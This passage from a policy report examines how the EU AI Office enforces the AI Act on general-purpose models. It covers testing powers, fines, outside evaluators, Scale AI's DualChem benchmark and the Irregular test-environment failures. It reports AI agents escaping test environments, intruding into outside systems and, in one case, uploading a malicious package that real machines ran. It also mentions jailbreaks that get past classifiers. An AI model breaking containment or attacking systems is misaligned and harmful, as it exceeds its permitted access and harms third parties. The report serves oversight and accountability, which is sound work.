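Article 55 sets out the extra duties. A provider must evaluate its model with up-to-date methods, including adversarial testing, in which testers attack the model to find its weaknesses. It must assess and reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents to the AI Office, and protect the model and the computers that hold it.

The act doesn't specify which tests to run. Most of the detail is in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, which independent experts drafted and the Commission published in July 2025. Its chapters on transparency and copyright apply to all providers, and its chapter on safety and security applies to models with systemic risk. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI have signed it. Under the safety chapter, a company writes a report on each model's risks before launch and gives it to the AI Office,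 so the office sees more than the public system card.

Signing is voluntary, and a company can meet its duties in other ways. But the Commission has said it will trust signatories more and send other companies more requests for information, according to Christoph (2026), *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* Meta is the best-known developer that has not signed.

The Code also asks signatories to have qualified, independent outsiders evaluate a model, as well as testing it themselves. A company can skip the outside test for a risk if the model is about as safe as one that has already been through the process, or if the company searched early for a qualified evaluator and could not find one. The developer makes the comparison and runs the search, so both exceptions leave it a lot of discretion.

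Henna Virkkunen, the Commission vice-president responsible for technology, has described outside testing as a legal duty for very capable models, according to DN's *Bruxelas quer mais explicações da OpenAI e da Anthropic*. Her description goes further than Article 55, which requires evaluations but doesn't specify who must carry them out. A developer that has not signed the Code could argue that tests by its own staff are enough. The AI Office has also held a workshop on how to judge evaluators' qualifications and independence, and published a report on it (European Commission, *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*).

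### Requests for information: Article 91

The Commission can ask a provider for the documents it must keep under the act and any other information needed to check whether it is complying. The AI Office may hold a "structured dialogue" with the provider before the Commission sends a request. The scientific panel, a group of outside experts, can also ask the Commission to send a request if the panel needs the information for its own work, according to *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information*.

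Each request must state its legal basis and purpose, list what the Commission wants, set a deadline and warn of the possible fines. A poor answer gives the Commission legal grounds to test the model itself.

### When the Commission can test a model: Article 92

Article 92 of the EU AI Act allows the AI Office to test a model for two reasons. It can check whether the provider is complying with the act, if the information it already has is insufficient. It can also investigate systemic risks at EU level, particularly after a "qualified alert" from the scientific panel. In either case it must first consult the AI Board, which has a representative from each member state.

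Article 92 does not provide for routine tests of every new model, and providers can launch a model without one. But when the AI Office investigates systemic risks, the second ground for testing, it needs no evidence that the provider has broken a rule. The words "in particular" suggest that it does not have to wait for an alert from the scientific panel either.

A set of detailed rules, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026), covers how an evaluation works. They came into force on 10 August, eight days after the powers themselves. The Commission must adopt a decision that specifies what access it wants, on what conditions and by when. It can demand:

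- use of the model through its programming interface, at a set speed and capacity
- the model's parameters and source code
- access to the machines that host the model
- the ability to inspect and change the model's internal state while it runs
- any access that the provider's own employees have

The provider must ensure that no technical restriction seriously interferes with the test. The regulation does not mention helpful-only versions or fine-tuning, but this rule and the one about employees' access should cover both. The Commission can also make the provider switch off any logging that would record the test. UK AISI asks developers for nearly all of this too and gets it when they agree.

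The regulation sets no minimum or maximum length for a test. The Commission chooses the deadline for access and can extend it if the provider gives good reasons. The regulation also has no rules on keeping a model contained during a test, though developers may well want such rules after the July incident at UK AISI.

The Commission can appoint independent experts to test models. It can choose them directly from the scientific panel, select them through an open call, or hire them under the EU's procurement rules. It has already hired contractors that include METR (The Irish Times (2026)). When it judges the experts' independence, it must consider shared ownership or staff and any contract with an AI provider in at least the previous 12 months. The provider can object to an expert in writing.

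Experienced evaluators who are also independent will probably be hard to find, because the people with the most experience of testing frontier models tend to have gained it by working with the companies that make them, often under contract. Under the regulation, the Commission must take such contracts into account, but they do not automatically disqualify anyone, so it can still appoint these people if it has to.

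### Confidentiality and the right to reply

Commission staff and appointed experts must keep business secrets confidential, and the experts must show that they have proper information security before they start. Neither Article 92 nor the rest of the regulation requires the Commission to publish an evaluation's findings. The public could therefore learn as little from a compulsory European test as from a voluntary American one, unless the case ends in a published decision.

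Before fining a company, the Commission must send it preliminary findings. The company then has at least 21 days to reply, in no more than 50 pages plus annexes. It receives the documents mentioned in the findings, with confidential parts removed. Outside lawyers and technical experts hired by the company can normally see the full file, but they may not show it to the company.

### Corrections, withdrawal and fines: Articles 93 and 101

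Under Article 93 the Commission can require a provider to take steps to obey the act, reduce a systemic risk, restrict a model's sale, or withdraw or recall it. These orders have different conditions, which may cause trouble. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 93 Power to Request Measures*, an order to obey the act covers the duties in Articles 53 and 54, which are mainly about documentation, copyright and having a representative in the EU. An order to reduce a systemic risk requires an evaluation under Article 92 that has raised a "serious and substantiated concern". The Commission may therefore have to test a model before it can order a safeguard such as a better classifier, although Article 93 does not attach that condition to the harsher step of withdrawing the model.

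A company can offer commitments during a structured dialogue, and the Commission can make them binding and close the matter. Christoph compares this to EU competition law, where companies often promise to change their behaviour without admitting they broke the rules.

The implementing regulation also lets the Commission order interim measures before it opens formal proceedings, if there is an urgent risk of serious harm and it finds on first examination that a company has broken the AI Act. These measures can include keeping a model off the market, and the regulation doesn't limit how long they last. This power is the nearest European equivalent of the American order against Fable 5, but it requires an apparent breach of the act, whereas Commerce needed only to say that the models required an export licence.

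Article 101 allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The maximum is therefore €15 million for any company with a turnover below €500 million. Christoph estimates that 3% would be more than €9 billion for Alphabet, Google's parent company.

The same maximum fine applies to a company that ignores a request for information or blocks an evaluation, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*. Christoph gives a lower maximum, 1% or €7.5 million, but that figure comes from the act's rules on AI systems, which are products built on models. A company might refuse access if the fine for doing so were much smaller than the fine for failing a safety test.

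### An imagined case

Suppose Sorrel, an invented American company with a turnover of €2 billion, launches a model in Europe in March 2027. Sorrel trained it with 4 × 10²⁵ operations, so the model counts as a systemic risk. Sorrel's report to the AI Office includes hacking tests, all run with the classifiers switched on.

In April the AI Office raises this in an informal conversation, and Sorrel promises to look into it. In May the Commission sends a request under Article 91 for results obtained without the classifiers. Sorrel replies in June that it has none. The information is now insufficient, so the AI Office consults the AI Board and the Commission adopts a decision in July. The decision requires Sorrel to provide a version without classifiers by 1 August, with its logs switched off.

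The Commission's preferred evaluator had a contract with Sorrel nine months earlier. Sorrel objects to the choice, although it had chosen that evaluator itself, and the Commission appoints a university team instead. In September the team reports that the model can break into a common type of hospital network, and that a simple jailbreak gets past the classifiers. Sorrel offers to rebuild the classifiers and to pay for a new outside test every three months. The Commission makes the offer binding.

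Sorrel would have risked a fine of up to €60 million if it had refused to hand over the model. If criminals had started attacking hospitals with the model in June, the Commission could have tried to take it off the market at once, provided it could point to an apparent breach, such as inadequate risk assessment.

Even with a cooperative company and a capable test team, European customers would have used the faulty version for six months. By September, Sorrel might well have replaced the model, and the Commission's finding would be about an old product. The Commission could shorten the process by opening an investigation of systemic risk in April, without waiting for a poor answer.

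### What the AI Office has done so far

The AI Office has preferred to talk with providers. The European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* calls its "technical compliance dialogues" "a first tool of choice" and reserves formal powers for cases in which these talks are not enough. The dialogues began in the year before August 2026, when companies already had to obey the rules but the Commission could not yet punish violations. The signatories of the Code also meet in a Commission taskforce. At its third meeting they discussed how to forecast when models will reach more dangerous levels of ability, according to CADE Project's *PAI Code of Practice meeting addresses AI risk forecasting and harmful manipulation*.

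The first formal requests for information went out within a month of the powers taking effect, on 24 August according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* and on 29 August according to Mondaq. One set asked about model security, outside evaluations and monitoring after release. The other went to companies that had neither published summaries of their training data nor taken part in the informal talks. The Commission did not name the recipients, but they included Chinese companies. Mätzler, whose firm represents providers in the EU, found the earlier approach very cooperative and says that providers of models with systemic risk received additional questions.

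The first serious case then involved OpenAI and Anthropic. It concerns the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents and the intrusions by Anthropic's models into outside systems during tests. Both companies gave the AI Office documents voluntarily. The Office judged them insufficient and sent formal requests, according to Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), which Constantin's *‘AI must remain under human direction’* (2026) summarises. UK AISI cannot follow up an insufficient voluntary answer with a formal request of this kind.

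On Friday 6 November the Commission sent the two companies more specific questions. According to the European Commission's *AI Act scientific panel holds second regular meeting*, it asked about every case in which a model had broken out of its test environment, whether the EU was affected, and what the companies had changed since. ECO's *Bruxelas volta a questionar OpenAI e Anthropic sobre incidentes com IA* (2026) reports that Virkkunen admitted the Commission had learned of some incidents from the press. She said the companies had reported incidents but sometimes did not know what their own agents were doing. A legal duty to report therefore cannot give the Commission facts that the developer has missed.

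Both companies had replied by 24 November, according to KultureGeek's *L’Europe va enquêter sur OpenAI et Anthropic après les piratages*. On 4 December Bloomberg's *Anthropic, OpenAI Face Formal EU Probes Over AI Agent Escapes* reported that the Commission planned to open formal proceedings that month or in January. A Commission spokesperson confirmed only that the Commission was assessing the replies.

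The Commission appointed the scientific panel's 60 members in June 2026 for two years. They advise on how to classify and test models, and they can send the AI Office a qualified alert about a model that seems to pose a concrete risk at EU level. Most are academics, but they include Marius Hobbhahn, a founder of Apollo Research, and Adam Gleave, a founder of FAR.AI. Both organisations have tested OpenAI's models. The panel held a special meeting about loss of control on 9 October, according to the European Commission's *AI scientific panel* page, and its members suggested questions for OpenAI and Anthropic.

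As of early December 2026, the Commission had not announced a qualified alert, an evaluation under Article 92, an order under Article 93 or a fine, so there is no European test result to compare with a developer's own. The AI Office may have examined models informally during its dialogues, but has published nothing about this.

### Does the law cover tests before release?

The case against OpenAI and Anthropic depends partly on a disputed exemption. The act does not apply to research, testing or development of a model before it goes on the market. *Deep dive into the AI Act* (gdpr.blog.hu, 2024) quotes a recital of the act that also excludes models used only for research, development and prototyping before release. Lawyers told the press in October that the two incidents might fall outside the act because both happened during tests.

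The Commission disagrees. Its spokesman Thomas Regnier said it can enforce the law from the testing phase onwards if a company loses control of a model and this affects the EU's internal market, according to The New Indian Express' *EU vows AI rules will protect Europeans. Will they?*. Virkkunen has argued that the rules cover a model's whole life cycle. Article 55 partly supports this view, because it requires providers to assess risks from developing a model as well as from using it. Bloomberg's sources suggested the Commission could treat the incidents as a failure of risk assessment during internal research.

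Much of this may depend on when each model was released. The exemption covers work done before a model goes on the market, so it gives little protection to a company still testing a model it already sells. Mythos 5 was already out during UK AISI's July test, but only to selected partners, and it is unclear whether that counts as putting it on the European market. The Commission's position is weakest for a model that nobody outside the company has used. Four members of the European Parliament want new legislation because they think the current rules leave Europeans unprotected against such experiments. One of them is Brando Benifei, who led the negotiations on the act.

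If a court ruled that the exemption applies until launch, the Commission also could not insist on AI Office tests before a model's release, when problems are easiest to fix. It would have to rely on the developer's goodwill, as UK AISI and CAISI do.

### Staff

The AI Office is small for the number of companies it supervises. In June, Virkkunen told Parliament that it had more than 140 staff, over 40 of them in the AI safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission’s AI Office*). Most people in that unit have technical backgrounds. In late July, Stan (2026), in *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team*, counted 36 people in the unit that evaluates models, while the Associated Press reported that the office was adding 38 people to monitor AI companies (McNeil, 2026, *EU to crack down on AI deepfakes, illicit imagery and hacking*). These counts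 may include some of the same people. By October, the whole office had around 125 staff.

The think tank Pour Demain recommended at least 160 people by 2030 just to supervise general-purpose models, Christoph reports. Benifei has asked for more technical staff and for political backing. Axel Voss, a German member of the European Parliament from Commission president Ursula von der Leyen's party, said that enforcement was "not on the level" he would like, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #112* (Uuk, 2026).

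The Commission can hire outside experts for each test and draw on the scientific panel. It has also appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, as lead scientific adviser, whose responsibilities include testing. He is also a member of the panel, which is supposed to send independent warnings to the AI Office he now advises from inside. The Commission is also building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models and is in close contact with OpenAI and Anthropic about them, according to etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026).

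Forty people can read the answers to information requests and run one or two evaluations at a time, but they probably could not test every important new model at the rate developers released them in 2026. The AI Office could still do useful work by choosing its targets carefully, because a company that does not know whether it will be tested has a reason to keep its own testing in order. This only works if companies believe the office can run a difficult test, which it has not yet shown in public.

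Enforcement faces political limits as well as limits on money and staff. President Trump has accused the EU of using its technology laws against American companies, and formal proceedings against OpenAI and Anthropic could make that dispute worse. The Commission fined Google a total of €890 million in July under a different law, so it is willing to take some of that risk. Christoph notes that the Commission's first cases under the Digital Services Act, which covers large online platforms, opened within months but produced no fines in their first year.

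### Models held back from Europe

The Commission's powers are weakest over models not offered in Europe. The AI Act applies to companies that put a model on the EU market, but the developers of the most dangerous models increasingly give them to a few chosen partners first. If none of those partners is in Europe, the Commission may have no legal power over the model, even though someone could still use it to attack Europeans.

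By June 2026 Anthropic had offered ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, access to its Mythos model. In the same month the American government barred foreign nationals from Mythos 5. ENISA was able to test Mythos only after months of negotiation, according to Boursorama's *L'Europe peut-elle vraiment protéger ses citoyens des dérives de l'IA?*, and an EU official who asked not to be named accepted that this could happen again. ENISA needed permission to run the test, which was not an evaluation under the AI Act. The results do not appear to be public.

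If the US forbids foreigners from accessing a model and the EU demands its parameters, the developer must break one law or leave the European market. The more Europeans pay for the model, the more revenue the developer would lose by leaving. The EU therefore has the most leverage over widely sold products such as ChatGPT, which usually have strong safeguards, and the least over restricted-access versions without those safeguards.

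In July the European Commission (2026) announced that it would work with ENISA on a "blueprint" for access to advanced models for cybersecurity. ENISA and the Commission's Joint Research Centre will also create a secure platform for testing AI in simulated networks. According to the plan, published on the Council of the EU's website, companies outside the EU develop most of the strongest hacking abilities. These measures should help European hospitals and banks obtain and use such models, but the blueprint cannot force an American company to provide a model that the US government wants to keep in the country.

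### Classified work

The AI Office has to assess nuclear, biological and hacking risks, but national governments hold much of the secret knowledge needed to assess them well. The EU treaties leave national security to the member states. France is the only member with nuclear weapons, and EU law does not oblige it to tell the Commission which of a model's answers about weapon design are correct. The Commission has rules for handling classified information, and national authorities can grant its officials security clearances. But a government that shares a secret normally controls who else sees it, so a test that used several countries' secrets would need each country's permission.

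The regulation on evaluations protects business secrets and other confidential information, but it has no specific provisions for classified material. Members of the scientific panel sign a declaration of confidentiality, which is not a security clearance. They come from across the EU and from countries such as the United States, Canada, Egypt and China, and few governments would share weapons secrets with all of them.

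The right to reply also makes secret evidence difficult to use. A company facing a fine is entitled to the documents behind the findings, and its outside lawyers can normally read them in full. The Commission can withhold documents in exceptional circumstances, but the company could then argue in court that it had no chance to defend itself. NNSA did not have this problem with Claude because it was helping Anthropic voluntarily and had no plan to punish the company.

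American secrets are even harder for the Commission to obtain. If the Commission asked Anthropic under Article 91 for NNSA's classified findings, an employee who knew them would break American law by disclosing them.

To get round this, a member state's own agency could run the secret part of a test and give the AI Office an unclassified conclusion, or a list of warning signs like the one NNSA wrote for Anthropic. The Commission could use that to decide which models to examine and which questions to ask. Before imposing a fine, the Commission would still need evidence it could show the company.

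## Outside contractors: the EU tender and Scale AI's chemistry benchmark

In July 2025, a year before it had the power to order tests, the AI Office invited bids for contracts worth €9.08 million. The contractors would work out how general-purpose models could cause large-scale harm and build tests for those dangers. The US institute, CAISI, developed a chemistry benchmark with the AI data and testing company Scale AI, and UK AISI has run hacking tests with the security firm Irregular.

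Governments hire outside contractors partly because they cannot recruit enough experts. Kai Zenner, a digital policy adviser in the European Parliament who helped draft the AI Act, has said that most member states are "almost broke" and are losing technical staff to better-paying companies, according to the Future of Life Institute's *The EU AI Act Newsletter #77*. He was talking about national regulators, but the AI Office competes for the same experts.

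Some of the expertise is also too narrow to justify a permanent post. A test of whether a model can help someone grow a virus needs virologists to write the questions and other virologists to answer them, so that testers have a human score for comparison. An uplift study needs many volunteers, but only for a few weeks.

Speed is another reason to use contractors. Scale AI's *First independent model evaluator for the USAISI*, the company's announcement of its agreement with CAISI in February 2025, argues that government-run testing would be costly and slow and would probably not keep up with demand. Scale sells testing and so has a commercial interest in this argument, but the AI Office's small safety staff does face this problem.

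### The AI Office's tender

Werner (2025), in *EU AI Office Opens €9 Million Tender for GPAI Safety Monitoring*, reports that the Office divided the work into six contracts, or "lots", and gave bidders until 25 August 2025. The money comes from the Digital Europe Programme, an EU fund for technology. *Your AI safety org could get EU funding up to €9.08M*, a post urging safety researchers to bid, lists the budgets of the first four lots. Those budgets leave about €2.3 million for the other two.

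| Lot | Budget | Known contractors |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks | €1.8 million | FAR.AI (lead), SecureBio, SaferAI |
| 2. Cyber offence | €2 million | Not announced |
| 3. Loss of control | €1.8 million | Not announced |
| 4. Harmful manipulation | €1.2 million | FAR.AI (subcontractor) |
| 5. Sociotechnical risks | About €2.3 million with lot 6 | Technopolis Group (lead) |
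| 6. Software for testing agents | See lot 5 | Not announced |

Sociotechnical risks are harms to society, such as the erosion of democratic processes. According to the official notice, the European Commission's *Artificial Intelligence Act: Technical Assistance for AI Safety*, contractors on the first five lots have broadly the same tasks:

1. They hold workshops with the AI Office to produce a model of the risk, scenarios of how harm could happen, and thresholds.
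2. They build new tests that are "private to the Commission" and fit existing public tests into the same framework.
3. They write a standard procedure and a reporting template for assessing risk with these tests.
4. They carry out complex evaluations on request, including red teaming and uplift studies.
5. They brief the Office regularly on new models, incidents, and methods of drawing out or limiting a model's abilities.

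The contractor on the sixth lot supplies software, cloud support and methods for testing models as agents, whatever the risk.

To take a hypothetical example of how the first two tasks fit together, the workshop might describe an untrained criminal who tries to grow a virus and gets stuck when a laboratory procedure fails. The contractors would then write a test of how well models diagnose failed procedures, and might set the threshold at a typical specialist's score. A model that scored above the threshold would get a closer look. The Commission still decides what to do about such a model, but private organisations help decide which results should concern it.

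FAR.AI, a research organisation that attacked ChatGPT Agent's safeguards for OpenAI in 2025, leads the first lot. *FAR.AI Selected to Lead EU AI Act CBRN Risk Consortium* (2026) lists three subcontractors: GovAI for threat modelling, Nemesys Insights for weapons expertise, and Equistamp for engineering. The work lasts three years. SecureBio (2026), a partner in the consortium, will adapt its Virology Capabilities Test for the Commission, write new tests for scenarios it does not cover, and measure how human experts score.

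Technopolis Group, a consultancy, leads the fifth lot with partners including the Dutch research organisation TNO and academics from Leiden and Oxford. The work started in January 2026 and will finish at the end of 2028. METR is also a Commission contractor. Its research on autonomous agents would suit the third lot, but no announcement appears to link METR to a particular lot.

If all six contracts last three years, the Commission is spending about €3 million a year on them, less than a twentieth of UK AISI's budget. An even split of the first lot among its six organisations would give each about €100,000 a year, enough for roughly one specialist. That pays for workshops and question sets, but a large uplift study with laboratory work could use up much of the money.

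By early December 2026, neither the Commission nor its contractors appeared to have published a risk model, a threshold or a test result from this work. The contractors had two years left and the tests are supposed to be private, so they may have delivered work that hasn't been published. But the Commission had not announced any evaluation under the AI Act either, so outsiders could not yet judge what it had received for its money.

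### DualChem

Scale AI published DualChem, a chemistry benchmark, in October 2026, 20 months after signing its agreement with CAISI. FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* reports that DualChem is the first benchmark from that agreement. The original announcement had suggested mathematics, reasoning and coding as possible subjects. CAISI chose chemistry after Scale asked which area of national security to begin with.

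CAISI and Scale AI worked under a cooperative research and development agreement, a standard American contract for joint research. It allows a federal laboratory to contribute staff, equipment and facilities, but not to pay its partner. CAISI therefore did not pay for the benchmark, and Scale gained a government partner whose name helps it sell testing elsewhere.

DualChem consists of 600 questions on subjects such as designing molecules and planning how to make them. Experts selected the questions, and evaluators with PhD-level knowledge reviewed them. The questions are "dual-use", meaning the answers could serve good or bad purposes, whereas earlier benchmarks mostly used openly harmful requests. Madhu Sehwag, who led the research at Scale, gave the example of asking how to synthesise a protein, because the same process can make a useful or harmful material.

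Scale ran about 30 frontier models on the questions. They were right about 50% of the time, and the best were right about 67% of the time. With 600 questions, a score of 50% has a standard error of about two points:

√(0.5 × 0.5 ÷ 600) ≈ 0.02

The best models' lead over the average is therefore real, but models within five points or so of each other are hard to rank.

FedScoop's report leaves out details needed to judge how dangerous a score of 67% is, such as how human chemists did and whether the questions were multiple-choice. With four options per question, guessing would score about 25%. A beginner also often needs several correct answers in a row. If a procedure depended on five correct answers and the model's errors were independent, the best models would get all five right about 13% of the time (0.67⁵) and an average model about 3% of the time (0.5⁵). Someone who could check each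 step and ask again would do much better.

A more troubling result is that the models' ratings of how risky a question was often differed from the experts', and when a model did recognise a question as potentially dual-use, it still answered in most cases. Answering isn't a fault in itself, because chemists routinely ask dual-use questions and a model that refused them would be useless to them. But Scale expected models to refuse more often when a question carried high risk and little benefit, and to answer more often in the opposite case. Sehwag said the researchers did not see this pattern. If a model answers regardless of this balance, something else, such as a classifier, has to stop the dangerous answers.

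Sehwag described the research as partly about how much help a novice gets from a model. A set of questions gives only indirect evidence of this, since no novice takes part. Scale's research lab measured it directly, using biology tasks done on a computer, in *LLM novice uplift on dual-use, in silico biology tasks* (2026). Novices with access to language models were about four times as accurate as those without (95% confidence interval 2.6 to 6.9). On three of the four tests with expert scores, they beat experts who had only the internet. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty in getting dual-use information despite the models' safeguards. Models working alone often did better than novices using them, so the novices were not getting the best results the models could give. Because the study covered biology, it doesn't show what a novice could do with DualChem's subjects.

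### Why the questions stay hidden

Max Fenkell, Scale's head of policy, told FedScoop that governments need their own tests because models learn tests that are widely distributed. Scale therefore did not release the DualChem questions publicly.

Suppose a model can answer half of the 600 questions, and 120 of them leak into its training data. If it memorises those, it gets 120 right plus half of the remaining 480, so its score rises from 50% to 60% although it is no better at chemistry. The government would then overestimate the danger. Leaks can also make a model look safer than it is, because a developer that had the questions could train the model to refuse only those, and it would still answer similar ones.

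Scale's questions are hidden from the public, but Scale presumably had to send them to the developers' servers to test closed models. FedScoop does not report whether the companies promised not to log the questions, a promise UK AISI asks for. Without it, the questions will become a weaker test each time somebody uses them.

### UK AISI and Irregular

UK AISI employs far more technical staff than CAISI, but it also works with outsiders. In November 2024 it offered a bounty for new tests and agent designs, according to AISI's list of its posts. The company Irregular later helped build the institute's harder hacking puzzles and worked with it on the March 2026 study of larger token budgets.

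Each tester ran its own private tasks, so the study partly checked one tester's results against the other's, and the two agreed. AISI cautioned that the samples were too small to give precise success rates.

Irregular also contributed a measure called cost per success, the cost of all attempts divided by the number that succeed. In an invented example, attempts capped at $2 succeed once in 100 tries, so each success costs $200. With a $10 cap, one in five succeeds, and a success costs $50. If the cap is raised until attempts cost $40 on average, only one in four succeeds, and a success costs $160. The lowest cost per success, $50 here, gives a government a rough estimate of what a sensible criminal would have to spend. UK AISI's account of the study does not mention any payment to Irregular.

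Irregular's main customers are AI developers. The Tel Aviv company was founded in 2023 and has raised about $80 million from venture capital firms, according to The Indian Express' *How do you safely test ‘superhuman’ AI models?* In early 2025 it helped Anthropic test Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and it assesses other companies' models before release.

In 2026 Irregular left an internet connection open in a test environment where the models had been told they were offline, and models from four developers attacked real systems. Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents* describes the internet access as unintentional. Three of the cases in which Claude got into outside systems happened this way. In one of them, Claude uploaded a malicious package to a public software library, and 15 real machines ran it. UK AISI's accident with Mythos 5 happened in a separate test that Irregular did not run.

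Martin (2026) reported on 7 August, in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, that Irregular would not tell him whether clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. In September, Google confirmed that its Gemini model had broken into three companies' systems during the May tests. Irregular then said it had told the affected developers in late July (Constantin, 2026, *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart*), so it presumably knew about Google when Martin asked. Confidentiality owed to its customer may explain the silence, but the public waited seven weeks to learn the extent of Irregular's mistake.

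### When the tester also works for developers

An evaluator that gets most of its income from developers has a reason not to embarrass them. It may soften its findings or avoid the tests most likely to produce bad results. The opposite bias is also possible, because a company that sells advice on fixing problems benefits from finding some. Irregular, for example, recommends safeguards after its tests.

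Scale's position is more awkward because Meta owns part of it. Meta bought a 49% stake and hired Scale's chief executive, Alexandr Wang, in June 2025, four months after Scale's agreement with CAISI. Meta builds models that a government might want to test for chemical dangers. Scale also has military contracts, including one from March 2025 for software to help plan the movement of ships and aircraft, according to the encyclopedia article *Scale AI*. Nothing suggests that these ties affected DualChem, whose subject CAISI chose, but Scale wrote the questions, tested the models and announced the results.

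The original agreement also let developers have Scale test their models and then choose whether to share the results with CAISI. Developers with good scores have more reason to share them, so the shared results would tend to make models look safer than they are.

In Europe, the same few organisations have several roles. FAR.AI has tested a model for OpenAI and now helps the AI Office decide which results should cause concern. Its co-founder Adam Gleave also sits on the scientific panel. The panel's warnings can lead to evaluations, which the first lot's contractors might carry out. SecureBio had a contract with CAISI before it won its European one. Sharing a contractor could make American and European results easier to compare, but a danger that SecureBio overlooks could be missing from both sets of tests.

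Excluding everyone who has worked for a developer would remove these conflicts along with much of the expertise. StartupCafe's *Un startup din Israel, în centrul incidentelor de securitate cibernetică*, which relays a CNBC report, describes Irregular as one of the few specialised suppliers of advanced security tests. OpenAI and Anthropic kept working with it after the accidents. A better protection is to have government staff choose the questions, interpret the answers and repeat a sample of a contractor's tests. Fenkell accepted part of this when he said the government has to analyse the results and make the policy decisions.

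### What the contracts require

The clearest safeguard in the European tender is that the new tests belong to the Commission alone. If contractors respect this, a developer that hires one of them cannot practise on the tests beforehand. This is hard to enforce, though, because someone who wrote a question for the Commission will still remember it when writing one for a developer. Six organisations will also handle parts of the chemical, biological and nuclear work, and a question or a harmful answer could leak from any of them.

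The official description of the tender does not cover conflicts of interest or secure storage, though the longer contract documents may well do so. When the Commission appoints experts to a formal evaluation, it must consider their recent contracts with AI developers. Scale's announcement of its agreement with CAISI mentions no rules on conflicts of interest or secure storage.

UK AISI also awarded a contract worth about £64,000 in October 2025 for an outside review of how it assesses risk, according to a notice on Find a Tender, the government's procurement site.

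Irregular's accidents exposed a different gap in security testing contracts. These contracts usually define the targets, the systems that are off limits, and when to stop, but those terms don't help if the test environment differs from what both sides believe it to be. SC Media's *AI testing contracts need a retrospective right*, a commentary from October 2026, argues that customers should be able to ask, months later, whether a newly discovered fault affected their tests. To answer, the evaluator would need to have recorded the software version and settings for every run.

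A government would need this right even more than a company does, because it might have restricted a model or cleared it for official use based on a faulty test. It would also want to hear about accidents directly. Irregular reported its mistake to its customers, and the European Commission learned of some of that summer's incidents from the press.
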